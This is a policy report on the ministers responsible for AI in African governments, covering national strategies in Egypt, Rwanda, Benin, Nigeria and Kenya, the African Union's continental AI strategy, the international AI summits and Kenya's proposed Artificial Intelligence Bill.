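# Ministers responsible for AI in African governments

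## The ministers behind the first national strategies: Egypt, Rwanda, Tunisia and Benin

In most African governments, the cabinet minister responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) is also responsible for artificial intelligence (AI). Titles vary: Egypt has a minister of communications and information technology, Rwanda a minister of ICT and innovation, and Benin, since May 2026, a minister of digital transformation. All are usually called "ICT ministers" for short.

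These ministers were probably given AI mainly because they already ran what it depends on. Their ministries build fibre networks and government data centres, put public services online and draft the rules on electronic data. But other ministries decide how AI is used in their own fields, such as diagnostic software in health and crop advice in agriculture. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries, describes AI responsibilities as spread across ministries, with coordination between them still at an early stage. An ICT minister therefore more often coordinates other ministries' work on AI than directs it.

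The minister's own powers are to draft policy and take it to cabinet, manage the ministry's budget, and supervise an agency or a telecoms regulator. The budget can be small. In November 2025 Benin's digital ministry, the Ministère du Numérique et de la Digitalisation (2025), asked deputies for CFAF 27.2 billion for 2026, about €41.5 million at the currency's fixed rate. That was 6.18% less than in 2025, which the ministry attributed to a fall in foreign funding. The budget had to cover everything from broadband to state media and had no separate line for AI.

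Other people and institutions are responsible for much of the rest. Presidents chair the cabinets that approve strategies, and they choose the ministers. In Benin the president appoints them by decree after consulting the governing board of the National Assembly, according to the June 2025 list of a new cabinet from the government's secretariat, the Secrétariat général du Gouvernement. Parliaments vote the budgets and pass the laws. Data protection authorities, where they exist, police the use of personal data. Rwanda's Data Protection Office does this, and UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda’s Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) counts it among the country's main AI institutions.

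A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets goals, priorities and responsibilities, usually for about five years. It does not bind companies. A policy sets out the direction and principles a government means to follow. In practice the two overlap, and Rwanda's National AI Policy, which comes with an implementation plan, serves as a strategy. Only a law creates duties that a court can enforce. Benin's strategy, for example, lists adopting AI legislation as a task still to be done. The OECD advises against rushing to legislate where regulators are short of staff and expertise, because better enforcement of existing data protection and consumer law may achieve more than a new statute.

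Mauritius adopted Africa's first AI strategy in 2018 and planned an update for 2026. The OECD's table of adoption dates lists Egypt next, in 2020, then Rwanda and Tunisia in 2022. Benin followed in January 2023. Most African countries still had no AI strategy in April 2026.

### Egypt

Amr Talaat became Egypt's minister of communications and information technology in June 2018 and held the post for more than seven and a half years. During his tenure, Egypt adopted its first AI strategy in 2020 and an updated one in 2025. That continuity is unusual, since in many countries the minister who launches a strategy leaves before its results can be judged.

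The OECD credits Egypt with a wider range of measures than any other early adopter. Schools teach AI skills from grade 4, and there is separate training for particular sectors. The government has created funds to widen access to computing and has invested in more data centres. It has also adopted a National AI Governance Framework, an open data policy and a privacy law with its own authority. The OECD gives no figures for any of these measures, so its account does not show their results, how many people Egypt has trained or what the training cost.

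The most concrete product is Karnak, a national large language model for Arabic. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on vast amounts of text so that they can answer questions, summarise and translate. They train commercial models mostly on other languages, and the OECD notes that African languages and contexts are badly underrepresented in the training data. Egypt therefore developed its own model, which the government regards as "sovereign digital infrastructure", meaning that the state does not depend on a foreign supplier for it. Karnak is open-weight, so Egyptian companies and researchers can download the trained model and build on it.

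Government offices already use Karnak to support services in Arabic and to process documents. Its developers tested the model against benchmarks and limited the computing power it uses, following what the OECD calls frugal AI principles. Karnak does not rival the most capable models, but this matters little to a ministry that wants to sort Arabic paperwork. The OECD finds more broadly that most of the value from AI comes from applications rather than from building frontier models.

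Talaat's term as minister ended on 11 February 2026, when President Abdel-Fattah El-Sisi swore in 23 members of a reshuffled cabinet. The House of Representatives had approved the nominations the day before, according to Ahram Online's *El-Sisi swears in 23 cabinet members in wide-ranging Egyptian gov't reshuffle* (2026). Talaat's successor is Raafat Hindi. Official English texts also spell his surname Hendy.

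Hindi set out his priorities a day later in *Engineer Raafat Hendy Minister of Communications and Information Technology* (2026), a statement on the website of the telecoms regulator, NTRA. He wants more and better online services, faster telecoms and internet networks, and digital services for villages under Decent Life, a presidential programme. He also hopes to raise digital exports, expand offshoring centres and attract investment in electronics manufacturing. AI appears in the headline, but in the text he promises only "advanced technologies" and does not mention the 2025 strategy or Karnak. One statement from a minister's first full day is weak evidence of a change of course, but it suggests that Hindi sees AI as one part of a telecoms and exports portfolio.

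On 29 June 2026 he met his Rwandan counterpart, Paula Ingabire, in Cairo. They discussed joint AI pilot projects in healthcare, agriculture, government services and local-language technology, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership* (2026). They agreed to work towards a memorandum of understanding on ICT, with no budget or start date so far.

### Rwanda

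Ingabire has been Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation since October 2018. Her ministry wrote the country's AI policy, and in 2026 she won cabinet approval for a new agency to carry it out.

Sources give different dates for the policy. *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is dated April 2022, and the OECD also gives 2022. The Kigali press dates its adoption to 2023, and iAfrica, a technology news site, reports that it was approved in April 2023. Most likely, the ministry finished the document about a year before the cabinet approved it.

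Two outside partners helped write the policy: GIZ, the German development agency, and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in Kigali, part of the World Economic Forum's network of technology policy centres. Its stated aims are to use AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and to make Rwanda "a global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI". Ingabire said in 2023 that skills accounted for nearly 70% of the policy, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation*. The policy recommended opening a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within the first year to carry it out. The OECD's policy database describes the office's job as coordinating institutions, monitoring progress and handling communications.

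Much of the money for practical projects has come from donors. In April 2025 the ministry signed a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation to launch an AI Scaling Hub (The New Times, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*, 2025). By June 2026 the hub had about 25 billion Rwandan francs, or $17 million, from several partners. It supports tools for forecasting medical supplies, diagnosing maternal health problems and assessing pupils' learning (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). These projects are still being developed, and it is too early to credit the hub with better health or schooling.

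Rwanda's cabinet, meeting under President Paul Kagame, approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. It is Rwanda's first public institution devoted wholly to AI; Ethiopia set one up earlier. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, Ingabire said Rwanda had spent years preparing, "but readiness is not the same as delivery". She said AI work was spread across several institutions, none with a mandate to carry it out nationally. She wants the agency to speed up implementation and address the shortages of usable data, computing power, skilled people and investment that hold it back.

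This frank account, from a minister who had been in charge of the subject throughout, amounts to an admission that an office inside a ministry could not do the job the policy gave it. It is uncertain whether an agency will do better. KT Press' *Rwanda’s AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026) pointed out that the government had published neither a structure nor a timetable when the cabinet approved the agency. The New Times editorial *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026, syndicated by allAfrica) supported the plan but warned against another layer of bureaucracy that duplicates existing work. It asked for clear mandates, measurable goals and adequate funding.

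Staffing began in the autumn. On 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officials, whose careers allAfrica summarised:

- Olivier Twagirayezu, chief operations officer, had directed the AI Scaling Hub since 2025. Before that he spent five years at Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital development.
- Jessica Ingabire, chief delivery officer, has a master's degree in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked as an analyst in the president's office from 2018 to 2020.
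- Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer.

None of the three posts is chief executive. The choice of Twagirayezu suggests the agency will grow out of the donor-funded hub.

The agency takes over much of the minister's work on AI. Its mandate covers government services, research, skills, ethics, safety, industry and international partnerships, and iAfrica reported that it also absorbs the work of the ministry's AI office. Ingabire's ministry oversees the agency's establishment and appears to remain responsible for AI policy and for talks between governments, such as those in Cairo. C4IR, which she said the agency would not replace, works on policy ideas and on testing regulation. At least two of these bodies now share responsibility for ethics and foreign partnerships. The president, not the minister, picked the agency's senior staff.

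### Tunisia

The evidence that Tunisia was an early adopter is weaker. Its minister of communication technologies holds the digital portfolio. Nizar Ben Neji was minister in 2022, the year the OECD gives for the strategy, and Sofien Hemissi took over in August 2024.

The OECD credits Tunisia with a set of separate measures. The Chinese company Huawei is working with El-Khawarizmi, a Tunisian computing centre, on cloud infrastructure. Universities teach AI, primary schools teach coding, and the country has a data protection law. None of these measures needed a national AI strategy, and at least two fall naturally to the education authorities rather than the ICT minister. An entry in an international table does not establish that a cabinet approved a plan, funded it and put a minister in charge. The 2022 date is best treated as provisional, and it would be a mistake to rank Tunisia beside Egypt,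 which has a working language model, or Benin, which has a costed list of actions.

### Benin

The Council of Ministers, chaired by President Patrice Talon, approved Benin's strategy on 18 January 2023. The official minutes are in the Secrétariat général du Gouvernement's *Compte-rendu du Conseil des Ministres* (2023). Aurélie Adam Soulé Zoumarou was then minister of digital affairs, and her ministry had led the drafting.

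The Ministry of Digital Affairs and Digitalization's *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy 2023-2027* has 123 actions in four programmes. The first puts AI to use in priority sectors, the second trains people, the third provides state support for research, start-ups and foreign cooperation, and the fourth deals with governance. The drafters graded a long list of possible uses by technical difficulty, the state of the data and likely benefit. Some of these uses are very specific, such as predicting sorghum yields from drone images, spotting rice disease, choosing which taxpayers to audit, and cutting the time that critical containers spend in the port.

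Benin's strategy was expected to cost CFAF 4.68 billion (about €7.1 million) over five years. The government hoped to raise the money from the state, foreign donors and private investors. The cost comes to less than a billion francs a year, or about 3.4% of the digital ministry's 2026 budget. Rwanda's partners have put roughly twice as much into the Scaling Hub alone.

The document is weak on targets. The clearest one is for Benin to rise to Mauritius's level in the Government AI Readiness Index, an international ranking. Most of the other indicators are counts, such as the number of AI systems in operation or people trained, with no target figure. A minister could report progress on nearly all of them after a handful of projects.

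The digital ministry steers the strategy as a whole, and each of the other ministries runs the AI projects in its own field. The state's digital agency, ASIN, contributes to the technical work, and a conference of the ministries' chief information officers gives its opinion on progress.

Benin's ministers planned to amend the digital code and the criminal code later to cover ethics and liability in AI. Developers would have to assess a system's impact and monitor it throughout its life, much as they already must with personal data, but the plan did not specify which body would enforce this. In the meantime, the government intended to use three articles of the digital code to create a controlled environment where developers could test AI under lighter formalities. Three years later, Benin's entry in the OECD's list of national measures still consisted of its data protection law and authority.

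Adam Soulé Zoumarou no longer holds the digital portfolio. In 2026 Benin elected as president Romuald Wadagni, who had been finance minister for ten years. He named his first government on 24 May, hours after taking the oath, and gave digital affairs its own ministry, whose title includes the national AI strategy. Benin Web TV's *1st Government* (2026) called this the main novelty in the government's design. Mahuna Akplogan became the digital minister, and the Government of Benin lists Soulé Zoumarou as minister for communication, responsible for the media.

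The handover took place in Cotonou on 26 May. Benin Web TV reported that the outgoing minister looked back on nine years in charge of digital policy and listed fibre-optic networks, data centres and online access to criminal records and examination results. These are achievements in digital government more than in AI. The nearest thing to an AI product was GPT.BJ, a government chatbot to help citizens navigate digital, tax and labour law, which was still in development when her successor took over.

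Akplogan has a doctorate in AI from Toulouse, awarded in 2013, and worked for several years in French companies. In 2019 he co-founded iSHEERO, an association of data science and AI specialists. The first issue of the digital ministry's magazine, *Bénin Numérique* (Ministère du Numérique et de la Digitalisation, 2023), presented the strategy and profiled iSHEERO. From August 2024 he worked at Sèmè City, the state's innovation district in Cotonou, which is also the partner on GPT.BJ.

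Akplogan inherited the 2023 AI strategy, a five-year programme with about 19 months left to run. Benin Web TV wrote that the details of the AI strategy were not yet public when he took office. The 2023 strategy's actions and costs were already public, so the outlet was either mistaken or referring to a new plan.

He spent his first six months largely on education and foreign contacts. The government held a national AI olympiad for pupils, and its press kit quoted him on the ambition to make Benin an African reference for AI education. From 4 to 8 August he led a delegation to Addis Ababa to exchange experience on digital identity, data governance and AI, according to the Government of Benin's *Le Bénin et l’Éthiopie renforcent leur coopération dans le numérique et l’innovation*.

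He is not the only minister working on AI, even though it is in his title. In early November the minister of higher education, Sèdami Medegan Fagla, told a conference of university rectors that Benin would create an AI institute in 2027 (Tognon, 2026, *Bénin : Un institut d’IA attendu dans l’enseignement supérieur en 2027*). The strategy expires the same year.

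## The African Union strategy and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

While the first national strategies took shape, ICT ministers also began to discuss AI with foreign governments at the AI summits and with one another in the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. The summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in November 2023. Only three African countries signed the first summit's declaration, but nearly all African countries later signed one written in Kigali.

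### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, attended. The signatories agreed to study the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. None of the three African countries had a company building such models, so in practice signing committed them only to taking part in discussions.

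The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced separate texts from leaders and ministers. Ten countries, none of them African, and the EU issued the leaders' Seoul Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the ministers' statement the next day.

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Kenya was a founding member, and the only African one, when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, although it was not among the governments that had announced the plan in Seoul. Unlike most of the other members, it did not have an institute with its own staff and budget.

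The clearest product of Kenya's membership is a joint test of how well models' safeguards work in different languages. Singapore coordinated the test, which covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. The safeguards proved somewhat weaker outside English. Few other governments would have included Kiswahili, so even a small member can influence what the network tests. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made measurement and evaluation its stated purpose.

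### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU was preparing its own plan at the same time. Its Commission, the AU's permanent secretariat, coordinated the drafting with an AU working group on AI, regional economic blocs and UN agencies. UNESCO gave technical help and money, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the version sent out for validation that May. The people thanked in the final text are nearly all officials and experts, and the ministers' job was to approve the result.

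African ministers endorsed the African Union's continental AI strategy at an online meeting from 11 to 13 June 2024. The meeting was a session of the Specialised Technical Committee on Communication and ICT, which brings together the AU member states' ministers for those fields. Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for information and communications, chaired the committee. The endorsement was unanimous and more than 130 people took part, counting ministers and experts together, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The ministers also asked the AU to organise a continental AI summit.

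The ministers could not adopt the strategy on their own, despite the press release's title. They sent it to the Executive Council, which is made up mainly of foreign ministers, and the Council endorsed it in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas:

- using AI for development, above all in farming, health, education, public services and climate adaptation;
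- reducing its risks;
- building up electricity, broadband, computing power, data and skills;
- cooperating within Africa and with the rest of the world;
- attracting public and private investment.

Fifteen action areas follow from these. They range from regulation and technical standards to start-ups, school curricula and Africa's part in global negotiations.

Under the African Union strategy, member states should each write a national AI strategy and set up bodies to govern AI. They should declare AI a national priority, find domestic funding for it, train specialists and persuade them to stay, and support start-ups. They should also write rules for the safety and security of advanced systems. This list is demanding for an ICT minister because the finance ministry controls the money and the education ministry controls most of the training.

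Under the African Union strategy, the Commission is also to produce a five-year implementation plan, find new ways of financing AI, and help African governments agree common positions before major international meetings. The strategy says governments need this help because most meetings on AI take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and African officials often hear about events too late or lack the technical background to follow them. One remedy it proposes is for African states to bid to host such events.

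The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030:

- **2024:** preparation.
- **2025–2026 (phase 1):** governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training, along with an AI advisory board and centres of excellence.
- **2027:** a mid-term review.
- **From 2028 (phase 2):** the core projects, adjusted in the light of the review.

Phase 1 is largely paperwork, some of it necessary, so most of what a citizen might notice comes in phase 2. That leaves at most three years for the core projects.

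The strategy is voluntary for member states, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. How much of it a country carries out will depend on political will there. The AU can offer training, advice and help in finding donors, and it plans a readiness index and a public dashboard that would at least make slow progress visible.

### Paris and Kigali

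France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's final statement was about making AI inclusive and sustainable, subjects closer to the AU's strategy than the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley Park. The AU Commission signed it, as did seven African countries: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement.

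African turnout was much larger two months later, when Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. The summit's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is dated 4 April 2025. The posted text lists 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa as signatories. It describes the people who signed as ministers and officials but does not name them. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, later reported that 49 AU member states backed the declaration. The declaration's own list is better evidence, although a few governments may have added their names after the summit.

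The two large countries missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania. Congo had broken off diplomatic relations with Rwanda that January over the war in eastern Congo, which probably explains its absence. Tanzania's is harder to explain.

Crystal Rugege, who heads the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, presented the principles as sovereignty, inclusivity and diversity in African AI, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. The commitments are more specific than those principles. Governments promised to:

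- share open datasets in fields such as health and farming;
- build regional data centres for high-performance computing, under African control and spread across the continent;
- give universities and start-ups affordable access to that computing power;
- favour African suppliers when they buy AI, and use the continental free trade area to help those firms sell across borders;
- align their national AI policies with the Continental AI Strategy.

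The ministers also endorsed a scientific panel and an Africa AI Council. The council comes under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, co-chair. They placed the main new body outside their own AU committee, and the declaration does not explain how the council and the ministers' committee should divide the work.

The best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would be roughly 3,500 times the size of Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub. The fund would use public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, invest in African AI companies, train specialists and support research. The declaration does not name any contributors, a manager or a starting date.

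A year after Kigali, the AU still had no AI fund. In April 2026 its Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI" (*Communiqué*, 2026), but gave no amount and did not mention the Kigali pledge. The Continental AI Strategy had proposed a regional fund in 2024, which may or may not be the same as the Kigali fund. Either way, the $60 billion pledge is best read as an ambition.

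Ministers and senior representatives from Kenya, Malawi, Namibia, Nigeria and Uganda tried a smaller version of the shared computing plan at AfricaCom, a telecoms fair in Cape Town. They issued a joint communiqué on shared AI infrastructure and training, IT-Online reported, and called on African leaders to pool resources and investment. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's ICT minister, proposed running regional data centres on her country's green hydrogen and said that sensitive data should stay within national borders.

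South Africa's communications ministry and the African Telecommunications Union hosted the forum. In a keynote speech, Huawei's president for sub-Saharan Africa recommended that governments plan national or regional AI computing centres modelled on China's. He said this would strengthen digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, computing infrastructure and software it depends on. Huawei sells the equipment for such centres. A government that bought one could keep its data at home and still depend on a foreign company for chips, repairs and upgrades. The ministers did not settle in their communiqué whether dependence on foreign data storage or on foreign equipment suppliers matters more.

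### New Delhi and the first phase of the strategy

In February 2026 the AU raised AI to the level of heads of government. Its Assembly, meeting in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February, named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, AU champion for AI and digital health, and made new technologies part of the AU's theme for 2027. India opened the next AI summit in New Delhi on 16 February. The summit dealt mainly with wider access to AI, which African ministers had been asking for since 2024, and its declaration was again voluntary.

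The UN has since opened another forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was meant to give countries with less AI capacity more of a say. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the Continental AI Strategy as a way for African states to coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. She asks how much influence this can bring while control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated elsewhere. African governments can now join international talks on AI fairly easily, but it is harder for them to arrive with an agreed position and the technical staff to defend it.

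Within Africa, phase 1 of the strategy has made the most progress on national strategies. In July 2024 the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief by Tombe and Kilungu (2026) for the Stimson Center in Washington, puts the number at 13 by April 2026, with another 14 strategies in preparation. Its count omits Kenya, which had already published its strategy. Neither list includes Tunisia as having a finished strategy, which is another reason to doubt the OECD's 2022 date for it.

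Libya is among the 13, although the formal launch seems to have come later. *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in June that the prime minister, Abdulhamid Dbaiba, had announced an AI ethics charter and a 2026–2030 strategy with 35 initiatives. Dbaiba heads the Government of National Unity, whose authority does not extend to the whole country. Gabon was still finalising its strategy at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*), and South Africa had published no final plan by 5 December (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*).

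The AU's contribution to this is difficult to judge. Several governments had begun drafting before July 2024, and other organisations were helping them. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 states, began consultations on national AI strategies in July 2026, starting with Kenya and Zambia, according to Whitehead's *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (2026). The AU strategy probably helped most by giving officials a template and a reason to put the subject before cabinet.

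Progress on institutions has been slower. Tombe and Kilungu found that the independent oversight bodies foreseen in the strategy did not yet exist anywhere in Africa. Kenya has a task force, Mauritius a working group, and Egypt and Zambia national councils, but these are all government bodies with limited oversight powers. They could hardly investigate a complaint against the government itself, the case that most worries the two researchers.

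The AU's own new bodies were also at an early stage. An advisory group on AI was working by April 2026, but it covers governance, peace and security. The Peace and Security Council directed the Commission only to "explore" an African centre of excellence, although the strategy had scheduled such centres for 2025 and 2026. An African charter on trustworthy AI was still only a proposal. The Council supported the gradual development of "frameworks/charter" for governing AI, consistent with international humanitarian law and meaningful human control, but it set no deadline and did not assign anyone to write one.

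### Libreville and the East African Community

The ICT ministers returned to the strategy in Libreville, Gabon, in the last week of October 2026, with two months of phase 1 left. The agenda included drafts of an action plan, a financing and investment plan, and guidelines on governance and regulation, all for carrying out the strategy. Nigerdiaspora's *Union africaine : Libreville accueille la 6e session du Comité technique spécialisé* reported the programme from an AU press notice. The strategy was supposed to have an implementation plan covering five years from 2025, but the plan was still a draft nearly two years into that period.

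Romero Rams (2026) reported in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* that the ministers called for faster delivery of the continent's digital commitments and progress towards a single African digital market. Channel Africa's *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon* adds that they wanted more investment in local technology, AI and cybersecurity. Neither account mentions a decision on the three drafts.

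Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, presented six priorities, including AI. She argued that AI cannot be separated from connectivity, data governance and cybersecurity, and asked for investment in cross-border fibre, regional data centres and cloud infrastructure. She also said citizens should see concrete results, such as cheaper connections, jobs and better public services. The ministers were also due to prepare for the International Telecommunication Union's conference in Doha, under the heading "Africa's road to Doha".

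Ghana took over from Lesotho as chair of the committee for a two-year term. The new chair is Samuel Nartey George, Ghana's minister for communication, digital technology and innovations (B&FT, *Samuel Nartey George assumes chairmanship of AU communication, ICT committee*, 2026). He will therefore chair the committee during the 2027 review and most of the first year of phase 2.

George set out his approach on 3 November at the Africa Internet Governance Forum. "A divided Africa is easy to ignore," he said, according to *Sam George Urges Africa to Speak With One Voice* (2026). He wants African countries to help write the rules for new technologies instead of adopting those made elsewhere, and he stressed that unity does not require identical national policies. That is a realistic aim for a committee that cannot compel its members, but it leaves open what the common position would contain.

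Regional blocs may settle some of the detail sooner. On 2 November, The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026) reported that ministers of the eight-country East African Community (EAC) had approved an introductory AI module for university students of all subjects. The ministers told member states to consider adding it to degree programmes but, again, did not require them to do so.

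By 17 November the EAC's ministers also had a draft regional AI strategy to consider, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). Congo and Tanzania, the two large countries missing from the Kigali declaration, are both members of the bloc, so the draft could bring them into a common approach. But Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda belong to the AU, the EAC and COMESA, so their ministers may soon have to reconcile three regional frameworks with their own national plans.

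## The strategies of 2024 to 2026: Nigeria, Kenya, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Uganda, Ghana and South Africa

None of these seven countries was on the AU's July 2024 list of states with a stand-alone AI strategy. By December 2026, Nigeria, Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe each had one. South Africa had published its minister's draft policy, then withdrawn it because reporters found errors in it. In Kenya, a senator proposed an AI law before the ministry did.

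### Nigeria

Bosun Tijani has been Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy since August 2023. Before that he ran Co-Creation Hub, a Lagos technology incubator he co-founded. His ministry brought Nigerian AI specialists together in April 2024 to begin work on a national strategy and released a draft that August. The draft had five pillars: infrastructure, a domestic AI industry, adoption across the economy, ethics, and governance. The revised text dates from 2025.

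Tijani gave his own version of the priorities in November 2026, which Jeremiah (2026) reported in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*. He said a country needs connectivity, computing and data infrastructure, data, skills and research, and sound policy and institutions to benefit from AI. The largest sum he mentioned was $2 billion for 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. He also said the government was setting up shared computing capacity for researchers and aimed to train three million technical workers. He expects private companies to turn these into products and jobs. Much of his AI programme is therefore telecoms policy, which his ministry would probably pursue anyway.

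The main exception is N-ATLAS, a language model that the government launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It works in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, and Tijani now lists Ibibio as well. Others can download and adapt it, as they can Egypt's Karnak. Its developers took a model from the American company Meta and trained it further on Nigerian material. This is much cheaper than building a model from nothing, but it leaves Nigeria dependent on a foreign company for the underlying model.

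Tijani wants to extend the project to the rest of the continent. On 23 July 2026 he announced the ATLAS Network at an African Telecommunications Union conference in Abuja and invited all the union's member states to join. Governments, universities and companies would use the network to build models for African languages. He said that modern AI meaningfully supports fewer than 2% of those languages (Nnamani, 2026, *Nigeria unveils continental AI initiative ATLAS Network*). He called the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, a key partner. The need is real because commercial developers have little reason to serve languages with few paying users. But at its launch the network was mainly an invitation to join, and its value will depend on which governments contribute data and money.

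A second proposal is less developed. In June 2026 Tijani set out a "vision" for a National AI Trust, billed as the first institution of its kind in the world (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). To become an institution, the Trust would need a legal basis, a budget and someone to run it. It is best treated as a proposal rather than as one of the bodies that govern AI in Nigeria.

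### Kenya

Kenya has had four ICT ministers (called Cabinet Secretaries) since the first African AI strategy appeared in 2018. Joe Mucheru served until October 2022 and Eliud Owalo until July 2024, when President William Ruto dismissed almost his entire cabinet during mass protests. Margaret Ndung'u served from August to December 2024. William Kabogo, a businessman and former governor of Kiambu county, took office in January 2025.

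Kabogo launched the National AI Strategy 2025–2030 that March, barely ten weeks into the job, so most of the drafting took place under his predecessors. The strategy's three main pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Its estimated cost is KSh 152 billion, or about $1.2 billion, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. That is more than a hundred times the cost of Benin's strategy. A figure this large is probably an estimate of what Kenya would need rather than money the treasury has set aside.

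Kenya's strategy acknowledged that the country had no dedicated AI law and expected regulation to develop gradually as more of the economy adopted AI, according to the accountancy firm EY (2026). Kabogo promised an AI bill within four months, Citizen Digital reported. In July 2026 his ministry instead asked for comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. The draft, prepared by a committee drawn from several sectors, covers how Kenya should develop, use and govern these technologies, and one of its aims is "strategic autonomy". Kabogo said the public's ideas would shape the result, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Comments closed on 4 August.

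#### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

By then the Senate was already considering a bill. Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, had published the Artificial Intelligence Bill in February, and it had its first reading on 2 April. She cited the harassment of female politicians with AI-generated images as one reason for the bill, and she also wanted to close gaps in Kenya's science and data protection laws, as Nyarangi (2026) reported in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*.

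Her bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the Public Service Commission would interview applicants and send the president three names in order of merit. The president would nominate one and, with Parliament's approval, appoint that person for a five-year term, renewable once. The commissioner could inspect premises and records, summon witnesses, demand information from companies and impose fines.

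The commissioner would also classify AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. High-risk systems are those used in fields such as health, education, finance, security, employment and public administration. Anyone supplying or using one would first have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights, keep records of its data, and be able to explain how it reaches decisions. A qualified person would have to be able to overrule it where rights or safety were at stake.

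The penalties come in two tiers:

- **Up to KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both:** operating a system of unacceptable risk, deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment, or using someone's face or voice in harmful AI-generated content without consent. Failing to assess the effect on jobs also falls in this tier.
- **Up to KSh 1 million, six months in prison, or both:** failing to disclose required information, breaching ethical guidelines in a way that causes harm, or obstructing the commissioner.

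The penalties are oddly graded in places. A company that skipped an assessment of job losses would risk a far heavier sentence than one that gave the regulator false information.

Nyamu's bill would create a new regulator, the commissioner's office, which the ministry did not design. The bill describes the office as independent, but the Cabinet Secretary would have considerable influence over it. He would write the detailed regulations in consultation with the commissioner, present the office's budget to the National Assembly and recommend to the president whether to remove the commissioner.

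The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill, concluding that heavy fines, possible prison terms and continuous compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Most Kenyan AI companies are small and adapt open-source models trained by others. In an earlier article, *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* (2026), Ngugi pointed out that these companies cannot document how the original models were trained because they don't have that information. He also warned that new regulators would overlap with the data protection commissioner and the Communications Authority.

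Some of the criticism concerned provisions that may not be in the bill. Ngugi described three new bodies, including a separate AI Authority, and fines based on a company's turnover. Parliament's digest lists only the commissioner's office and an advisory committee, and gives the fines as fixed sums. The maximum fine of $39,000 could ruin a start-up but would have little effect on a bank.

The case for the bill rests on how Kenyans already encounter AI. Foreign companies built most of the models in use, and no Kenyan official can make them open their systems to an audit. But the banks that let software reject loan applications and the employers that let it screen out candidates are in Kenya. Ngugi thinks this argument for the bill is sound. In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango likewise argues that institutions must answer for such decisions,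 whatever software they use. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people some protection against automated decisions, but Kenya has no rules specifically for high-risk AI.

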